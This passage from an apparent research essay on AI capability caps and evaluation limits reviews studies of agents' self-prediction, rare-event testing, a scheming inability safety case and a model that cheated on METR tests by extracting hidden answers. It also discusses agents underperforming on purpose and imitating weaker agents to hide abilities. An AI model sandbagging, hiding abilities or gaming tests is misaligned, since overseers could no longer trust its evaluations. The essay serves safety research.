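Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the mirror image of this effect in business decisions. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than estimated. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85.

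A cap can produce the error even if the agent doesn't care about its option value. Suppose the cap is 0.4. Of the 100 plans, 90 have a true value of 0.3, and the other ten, which are the most useful for the job, have a true value of 0.5. Each of the ten has a 16 per cent chance of an estimate low enough to pass, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. An agent that takes the most useful plan that passes will therefore usually exceed the cap.

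Experiments have found evidence of this kind of error in constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to earn reward while keeping a running cost below a limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) traces the problem to a learning rule that adds the current cost to the lowest estimated cost among the next actions. If the estimates contain random errors, the lowest one is too low on average, even when the errors average zero. The rule passes this error back to earlier states. With five equally costly actions and errors of 0.1, the lowest estimate is about 0.116 too low. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and every state has fresh errors, the shortfall builds up to 0.9 × 0.116 / 0.1, or about 1.05.

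The paper compared estimated with true costs for two established training methods, and found that underestimates in high-cost regions led agents to break their limits. It studied costs rather than option values, but the same problem would arise in any system that picks the lowest of several noisy estimates. Attainable utility also has the opposite bias, because it is a maximum over policies, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The two biases depend on different choices, so an operator can't expect them to cancel.

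Selection causes less disappointment as the options' true values move further apart, because the option with the best estimate then tends to be the best one. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept this finding. Shared errors also reduce the effect of selection. If every estimate omits the same exchange, all the plans look too safe by a similar amount, and choosing among them adds nothing to that error.

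Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the plans' true option values vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the correction raises a reading of 0.25 to 0.45, which is over the cap. It requires a good idea of how large the errors are, which nobody has for routes missing from the model.

A simpler safeguard is to re-estimate the chosen plan with a second model. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the new estimate averages 0.5, however many plans the agent considered. This works only if the agent cannot consult the second model while it plans. If it could choose the plan with the lowest average of the two estimates, that average would be about 0.32 for 100 plans, and the plan would pass a check it should have failed.

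### A result that would settle the dispute

Turner was optimistic partly because people had declared his method doomed before, and the faults had turned out to be design choices he could change. He conceded that this fault was probably harder to fix, because it had remained after all the other improvements. A proof could settle the matter by showing that, for some measure, no self-imposed restriction or subagent can increase an agent's total influence by more than a fixed multiple of the increase in the measured figure. Or it might show that every measure based on an agent's own future choices fails in a sufficiently rich world.

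Without a proof, an experiment could still test the measures that people propose. Krakovna suggested an environment in which an agent can do a simple job without taking over the world, do the same job while taking over, or do nothing. With a good penalty, the agent should do the job without taking over for some range of λ, instead of switching straight from taking over to doing nothing. To test a cap, the environment should also contain the parts for a second agent, and it should be small enough for the experimenters to calculate exactly what the agent and everything it set going could bring about.

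The experimenters would then give the agent increasing planning power and compare that total with the measured figure. Some agents should have exact predictions and others noisy ones, to separate Armstrong's loophole from the selection of underestimated plans. If the gap stayed within a fixed margin as planning improved, an operator could lower the cap by that margin and rely on it. If the gap kept growing among agents with exact predictions, Armstrong's objection would hold for that measure, and better forecasts would not fix the measure.

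## How well present AI agents predict what they can do

A self-estimate can be no better than the agent's predictions about itself. The simplest way to test these predictions in a language-model agent is to ask it how likely it is to succeed at a task, let it try, and compare its prediction with the result. In most such experiments, agents greatly overestimated their chances, but they can also underestimate themselves, for example by expecting a task to take them much longer than it does.

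An agent's predictions of its own success can be good in two ways. Their average can match the share of tasks the agent completes, and they can be higher for the tasks it will complete than for those it will fail. An agent that completes half its tasks and predicts 50 per cent every time gets the average right, but its predictions don't show which tasks it will complete. The usual measure of how well predictions separate successes from failures is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

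### Predictions before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked each model for the probability that it would solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. They also switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while making its prediction. The model then attempted each task separately. Every model, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the rest. Overconfidence fell as general ability rose among Claude models, but not among Llama or GPT models.

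A second experiment attached payoffs to the predictions. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, which it could accept or decline. An accepted contract earned a dollar if the model succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The tasks came from a pool of 271 that all the original models had solved and a pool of 193 that all of them had failed. The experiment covered all 512 (2⁹) possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks. On average, accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing, while perfect foresight would earn $4.50 per sequence.

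The models saw the result of each contract they accepted, but varied in how much they learned from it. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, which is the right proportion. Its profits rose mainly because it declined more often, not because it got better at spotting which tasks it could do. At the ninth contract, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50 per cent.

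The case for self-estimates depends on agents acting on the predictions they report. The contracts offer some support for this, since a simple cut-off in the stated probability accounted for nearly all of each model's decisions. But the models had to state the probability and the decision in the same reply, and a model that has just written "90%" is likely to write "yes" next, whatever would otherwise have driven its decision.

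### Predictions during the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents get better at predicting their own success as they work on a task. They gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in software projects. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and had to predict its chance of success again after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o grew much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to complete, and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

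*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks, in which the average repair changes 107 lines of code. A second agent built on the same model made the predictions. It could read the code but not run it. It judged either the task before any work had started, the finished repair, or the finished repair with instructions to search it for bugs. The table gives average predictions, in per cent.

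| Model | True success rate | Before the work | After the work | After searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 |

Seeing the finished repair did not help the agents tell good repairs from bad. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex), though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the agent that reads it. In one case, the agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand because the repair depended on an exact name it could not look up. After seeing the repair, it estimated 82 per cent, but the repair failed.

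Searching for bugs removed between a quarter and two fifths of the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions fell about equally for good repairs (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), so an operator could have achieved the same result by subtracting a fixed amount from every prediction. The other two models' predictions fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude, although these differences too may be due to chance. Having a different model judge the repairs did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, Gemini was even more confident about GPT's repairs than about its own.

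The second agent made a different error when it judged Claude's unfinished attempts. Its average prediction of success was 58 per cent a quarter of the way through, 37 per cent at halfway and 17 per cent at three quarters, which was ten points below the true rate. The predictions fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed, so the drop was almost no help in telling them apart. An operator who asked for a prediction late in the work would have got an underestimate, even though the model was overconfident both before and after the work.

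Midway predictions may be poor partly because agents change their plans. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research questions. At the last step, AUROC averaged 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other signal they tried averaged more than 0.60. On one set of web-search questions, 87 per cent of runs contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5. One agent had to name a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent over four searches, then rose to 85 when a new combination of search terms led to the right man. The early figures were based on lines of search that the agent later dropped. Similarly, a purchasing agent's estimate on Monday would be based on the routes it was considering then, even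 if it later took another.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the newer ones are not reliably better at estimating their own accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions they had to research as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band. In one condition, its confidence averaged 98.5 per cent across 123 answers, of which 83 per cent were right. This gap of about 15 points is much smaller than those Kaddour and colleagues found, but the tasks were different and the model had already produced its answers when it rated them. Some models estimate their accuracy more closely on questions that involve no agent work. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 differed from its actual accuracy by about 7 points on average.

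The results on time are the most awkward for a cap. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long a task would take them. In an early trial, the agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled form and give an estimate in minutes as the first line of their output. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both guessed about an hour and a half for nearly every task.

| Model | Average prediction | Average time taken |
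|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99 minutes | 85 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The main study covered 222 tasks and three later models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and most forecasts were again too long. An agent that overestimates how long it needs will underestimate what it can do by a deadline. If the operator's goal were "rebuild this program within the hour", GPT-5.5's forecast of 72 minutes would imply failure, but its average run ended in under 20 minutes. Its programs passed only about 60 per cent of their tests, so ending early did not mean succeeding. An agent could therefore be overconfident that it will succeed while also overestimating how long it will take.

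It is also doubtful how much a model's predictions about itself draw on knowledge specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a rule while using tools, and then measured how often they did. The study covered nine sets of tests and 12 model versions, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model saw only a description of the situation, its predictions had almost no correlation with its behaviour (0.04). Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", the model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves correlated with it at 0.35.

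Eight of the nine test sets concern what models tend to do and only one concerns ability, so the findings are only indirect evidence of what an agent could bring about. In the ability set, models differed very little in which subjects they found hard, so self-knowledge could add little to the predictions. The wording of the question had one consistent effect. Where a high rate would be harmful, predictions were 15 points lower when a model was asked about itself than when it was asked about agents in general. The auxiliary goals that most worry an operator, such as getting into another company's systems, are harmful. If the same bias also affects predictions of what a model could do, it would lower the estimates for those goals in particular.

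An operator may therefore lose little by asking another model instead. Blandfort and Pawar gave a model and one outside model the same record of the first model's past behaviour, and the outside model predicted the rest of that behaviour better. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) had a fairly small model judge 609 coding runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A structured method of reasoning cut the average gap between its predictions and the real success rate from 0.19 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5, and to 0.11 for Claude. But the small model was judging work the agents had already done, and setting a cap requires an estimate of what they could do.

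### Signals inside the network, and training

A network may hold information that its answers don't express. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small language models arithmetic problems of two to four linked steps and secretly replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, detected the replacement almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models. Yet the four models that answered without extended reasoning showed no sign of doubt in any of their outputs (258 per model). When the experimenters demanded a confidence score, the models gave almost only the highest or lowest values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low ones.

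Although the probe could detect the planted error, it could not predict whether the error would spoil the final answer. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Other internal signals have predicted outcomes better. For a coding model with 14 billion parameters, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.81 on shell commands, 0.84 on database queries and 0.71 on Python, against 0.63, 0.62 and 0.56 for a method based on the probabilities of the model's words. All these models are far smaller than the agents an operator would most want to cap.

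Training can also improve what an agent reports. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state a probability of eventual success at every step and rewarded it by

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Honesty pays best under this rule. An agent with a true chance of 0.2 expects a reward of 0.84 if it states 0.2 and only 0.48 if it states 0.8.

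The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model, and the main test was a text game about household chores, in which it completed about a fifth of its tasks. Training cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. But the success rate among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident also rose, from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent.

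The agent improved at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, except in the first few steps of a second text game. In a simulated web shop, the setting closest to a purchasing agent's, AUROC on recorded runs rose from 0.46 to 0.85, but the agent succeeded too rarely in live trials to support a conclusion. The method also needs finished attempts to learn from, so a purchasing agent trained this way would learn how its usual kinds of purchase turn out, but nothing about trades it has never tried.

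### Which way the errors push a cap

When an operator asks about a named goal, overconfidence makes the agent's option value look higher than it is. Suppose the operator caps the chance of one goal at 0.5, and the agent is as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was about its finished work. The agent predicts a 0.77 chance when the true chance is 0.22, so the operator switches it off even though it was well under the cap. This is wasteful, but when the goal is dangerous, it is less harmful than leaving on an agent that exceeds the cap.

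The average hides some underestimates, which are the more dangerous errors. Across all the models and methods Kaddour and colleagues tried, agents put their chance of success at 0.7 or higher in 62 per cent of predictions about tasks they failed, and below 0.3 in 11 per cent of predictions about tasks they completed. If an operator set a separate cap for each dangerous goal and agents made errors at the same rate, about one in nine of the goals agents could achieve would get an estimate below 0.3.

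Correcting the overconfidence could make this worse. For GPT-5.2-Codex, fitting the predictions to known results almost closed the gap between the average prediction and the true success rate, but it did not improve the AUROC, which was 0.58. When predictions separate successes from failures this poorly, calibrated predictions must all lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35 per cent, even for tasks that the agent would complete every time. The uncorrected predictions were much closer to the truth for those tasks, though they were wrong about most tasks overall.

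Most of the predictions in these experiments were about a single attempt, but a cap depends on the agent's attainable options, which cover everything it could do, including trying again. If an agent has a 35 per cent chance of success on each attempt, can make five independent attempts and loses nothing by failing, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88 per cent. A prediction of 73 per cent would then be too high for the single attempt the experimenters asked about and too low for the five attempts that matter to the operator. Better tools or instructions would widen the difference, as they do when outside testers try to get an agent's best performance.

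This overconfidence does not make an agent's estimate include routes the agent has missed. In the first purchasing example, an agent that had never heard of the online exchange would put its four chances at 0.9, 0.2, 0 and 0. If it were overconfident and reported 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 instead, the average would rise from 0.275 to 0.375, still under the cap of 0.4, while the true value is 0.725. Overconfidence would bring the estimate up to the true value only if the agent also claimed a good chance at goals for which it could see no route. Gemini 3 Pro came close to that, as its advance estimates averaged 99 per cent, but a figure that hardly varies from task to task would stop every agent built on that model, whatever routes were open to it.

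In all these studies, the experimenters chose the tasks. None of them asked an agent to list the routes open to it and then checked the list, so the results don't show how many routes an agent would leave out. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments on tasks where a model tries to get harmful code past a monitor, which would show how well models recognise a real opportunity when they see one. A more direct test would be to place the agent in a copied market with, say, 20 working routes to log-in details, ask it to name all it could find before it acted, and count how many it left out. An agent may also underperform or underreport on purpose, so a short list or a low prediction would not by itself show that it knew of nothing more.

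## Whether finding no dangerous option shows that there is none

Suppose auditors run the purchasing agent 1,000 times and it never obtains log-in access to another company's systems. It may be unable to, or it may have run out of time, had poor instructions, held back on purpose or never come across the online exchange. The auditors' records could look the same in every case.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish lower bounds on what an AI system can do, but not upper bounds. A success proves that the system has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the system's best performance. For example, in one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory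 error in software. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and 100 per cent in several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people, where a red team only has to outdo the attackers. They think this is possible in principle, though they doubt that current tests achieve it. An agent acting on its own might use abilities that no tester brought out, or learn new ones while it works.

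### Failures that depend on the budget

More recent experiments support the warning about failed tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tests with far higher limits than usual. In the five sets they ran specially for the study, each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. A model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

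Scores kept rising past the usual budgets in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and several other areas. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can understate ability more as models improve. A time limit or a cap on steps can also stop a score from rising before the model reaches its limit.

A cap is a limit on the best an agent could do, but benchmark scores are usually averages. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that only averages need large samples. A few long, realistic attempts can show more of what an agent can do, especially if people step in when something irrelevant blocks it, such as a CAPTCHA.

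### Why an agent can hide an ability but not fake one

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of the one-sided claim by asking which inputs an agent and its evaluator can tell apart. An agent's reply can depend only on differences the agent perceives. In Mahran's "echo test", the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it cannot tell apart from that input.

Suppose there are four voucher codes, A, B, C and D. The auditor can tell A and B from C and D, but sees no difference within either pair. An agent that can't tell any of them apart has to give the same reply to A and C, so it fails on at least one. An agent that can tell all four apart can pass by answering as though it saw only two kinds, and the auditor can't distinguish it from an agent that does see only two. Passing therefore shows that the agent can make at least the auditor's distinctions, but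 doesn't rule out that it can make others.

If an agent perfectly imitates a weaker one, no test of its behaviour, however demanding, can reveal the imitation. A more discerning auditor may help, but only if the imitation has flaws the auditor can detect. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated.

This worst-case result doesn't consider whether an agent could devise and carry out a perfect imitation, and tests might detect an imperfect one. It also concerns distinctions, which are necessary but not sufficient for an ability. The proof shows that tests alone can't guarantee there is no dangerous option, but it doesn't show that finding none is uninformative.

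### How far clean trials can shift belief

One reply to Barnett and Thiergart is to let an upper bound rest on stated assumptions. They propose something close to this in a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), where they ask regulators to make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Developers would have to defend their test tasks, their elicitation, and the claim that they have considered every way the system could cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart are again more hopeful about misuse than about systems that act on their own.

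Another reply is to give up certainty and ask how probable danger is after a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July, compares two hypotheses. If the system is dangerous, each trial produces harm with probability q₁. If its risk is acceptable, the probability is q₀, which is lower. After n independent trials without harm, the odds shift towards safety by a factor of

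((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))ⁿ

In the simplest case, a safe system never produces harm, so q₀ is zero. If a dangerous system would produce harm once in a thousand trials, 1,000 clean trials favour safety by a factor of (1/0.999)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. An operator who started with a 50 per cent chance of danger would now put it at 27 per cent, and would need about 4,600 clean trials in total to get down to 1 per cent. If the dangerous system would produce harm only once in a million trials, 1,000 clean trials give a factor of about 1.001, which barely changes the operator's estimate. Getting down to 1 per cent would then take about 4.6 million clean trials.

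Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest shift that one result could produce within a given budget. Relabelling or regrouping the results afterwards can't raise this ceiling, but more sensitive scoring can, because testers then look for a more common event. For example, the purchasing agent's auditors could count every visit the agent makes to the exchange, instead of waiting for the agent to buy log-in details.

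Kaur usually assumes that an acceptable system causes harm half as often as a dangerous one, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The table shows how many trials without harm it takes, under that assumption, to shift the odds towards safety.

| Dangerous harm rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
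| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds of danger only when the dangerous rate is above about one in 72,000. Clean results are substantial evidence when the rate is well above that. If the rate is one in a hundred, a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can shift the odds by a factor of nearly 14. It is then stronger evidence than a single harmful reply would be. Below a rate of about 1.3 in a thousand, the single harmful reply is the stronger evidence.

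These figures depend on the trials being independent. Suppose 1,000 trials consist of 40 basic requests in 25 variations each, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The trials then provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the factor of 2.7 falls to about 1.3. The auditors must also assume a harm rate for a dangerous system, and Kaur acknowledges that there are few published estimates.

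### When the agent needs only one success

A harm rate is a natural measure for a chatbot that might give one bad answer in 10,000. With a dangerous option, the operator cares whether any route to it exists that the agent could use. Kaur treats this as a separate question, comparing a system that could produce the harmful result under some procedure with one that never could. A reproducible harmful result is close to decisive evidence that the system is the first kind. If the procedure that produces it is rare enough, finding no harmful result barely changes the odds, because both systems would probably pass the test.

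The agent also needs to find the route only once. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-million chance of discovering the exchange. If 1,000 copies of the agent make 3,000 runs each, the chance that at least one finds it is 95 per cent. If that copy writes down the address where the others can read it, they can go straight to the exchange.

Researchers can forecast some rare events from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each of many requests would produce a harmful reply, then studied how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase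 in requests, as the method assumes, the riskiest of 100,000 requests has about a 2 per cent chance of producing a harmful reply.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their wider tests of the riskiest request, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. Forecasting this way is much better than only reporting that none of the first 900 requests worked, but it assumes that the later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

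Software testers can estimate how much they have not yet found. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through a program as a species, and testing as a search for new ones. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test finds a new path is the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 runs of the purchasing agent turned up four routes only once each, the chance that the next run finds a new route would be about 0.4 per cent, and the chance that it finds a new and dangerous one can't be higher.

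This partly addresses the problem of missing routes, since nobody has to name them, but it only describes what the same kind of search would find next. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the resulting assurance to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. A more capable agent, or one with a friend on the exchange, would search differently.

Auditors rarely draw their test cases at random from all the routes that exist. Suppose there are 100 conceivable routes to log-in details, of which five work. If auditors could draw 60 times at random from all 100, they would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one that works. But if they know only 80 of the routes, and the five are among the other 20, they will find none, however many trials they run. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of cases puts no upper limit on harm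 under another unless something links the two.

### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

If every dangerous route required the same skill, testers could test for that skill instead of listing the routes. Google DeepMind used a similar argument in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will argue that a system is unable to cause serious harm, and that other arguments will replace this one as systems become more capable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how developers could make an inability argument about hacking by deriving test tasks from a list of risks.

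DeepMind's argument concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both situational awareness (a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and stealth at the level of the most skilled people. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If the first claim is true, the tests are evidence against every route to severe harm through scheming, including routes that nobody has thought of.

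In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, but developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion.

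Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a settings file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the 11. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. DeepMind also offered no argument to rule out deliberate underperformance, which it had listed as a limitation.

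The second counter-case is evidence against the idea that harm requires stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so it would also stop a less stealthy model. Barrett and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over 460 million dollars in 2012 after a faulty software release sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Nobody needed to hide anything, because the release already had access to the market. The accident doesn't prove that a scheming model would get similar access, but it does show that severe harm can occur without the stealth DeepMind tested.

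The third counter-case is that tests of a model do not cover the practices of the company developing it. A test result may not apply to the next version, and a model used inside the company might be able to tamper with the software that tests it. Developers therefore also need evidence about how they control changes, protect their tests and respond to warnings.

The reviewers thought the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. They declined to publish numbers for these judgements because the probabilities would be highly subjective. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research.

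They concluded more broadly that tests of behaviour can't by themselves justify a deployment that might cause severe harm. They note that safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for such systems. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion independent trials without a failure, or 95 years at one trial a second.

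### Three time horizons for one model

All of this assumes that testers can agree on what counts as a success. That assumption failed when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

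| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model and the same recorded attempts. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how well a model does the intended work. But an operator who caps attainable options wants to know what the agent can bring about by any means, including forbidden ones. Breaking into a file to get the answer is a conversion route, and counting it as a failure leaves it out of the estimate.

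Using the highest figure wouldn't solve the problem, because a fault in METR's test environment may not exist elsewhere. An operator would have to find out which of the tricks work where the agent will run. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

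METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This is a reasonable judgement of the upper limit of the model's abilities, but it depends on the model fitting the trend, which the time-horizon test couldn't confirm.

### What would justify an upper bound

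A credible upper bound has to specify an outcome, a system, a period and a set of resources. For example, someone can check the claim that "this agent can't obtain another company's log-in details within a month, using these tools and this budget". Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind's claim covered only the model or also its tools and memory, each of which could give the agent more options.

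The best support for concluding that no dangerous option exists would be a restriction that applies to every route to harm, including routes nobody has listed. DeepMind looked for one in the model's skills. Such a restriction is easier to find in the agent's surroundings, if people built them. Suppose the purchasing agent's only connection to the outside is a program that accepts only orders for products on an approved list, with no room for a message. Engineers can inspect that program, prove things about its code and pay outsiders to attack it. Their conclusion would depend on whether the program is the only connection, and on what people do with the products that arrive.

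Tests would be more informative if the testers had shown that they can detect dangerous abilities. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference system known to have the dangerous ability. If a full testing campaign exposes 90 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of acceptable ones, one clean campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9. This is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts provide at a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the campaign instead wrongly flags 85 per cent of acceptable systems, the factor is only 1.5. A copied market with a known number of working routes could test the auditors as well as the agent, but only on routes that somebody had thought of.

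The testers' effort should at least match the resources the agent will have later, and they should report how the agent's score changes as they increase that effort. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there is no clear point when testers have done enough, since further improvement is always possible. The bound would therefore need an expiry date, and it should expire early if the agent gets a new tool or a new version of the model.

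Evidence against deliberate underperformance has to come from something the agent can't control. Mahran shows that an agent controlling one channel, such as its written reasoning, can hide only what the evaluator couldn't learn from the other channels, provided the evaluator compares them. Server logs the agent can't alter could be another channel. They would record what the agent did, but wouldn't reveal an ability it never used.

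An operator could then add up the remaining doubts. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent has an overlooked connection, a 2 per cent chance that it held back, a 2 per cent chance that more effort would have brought out the ability, and a 0.5 per cent chance that the clean results were luck. The chance that at least one of these is true is at most 5.5 per cent. If nothing else could make the bound fail, the operator can be at least 94.5 per cent sure of it, which is short of the 99 per cent that the first example required. More trials of the same kind would reduce only the 0.5 per cent chance of luck.
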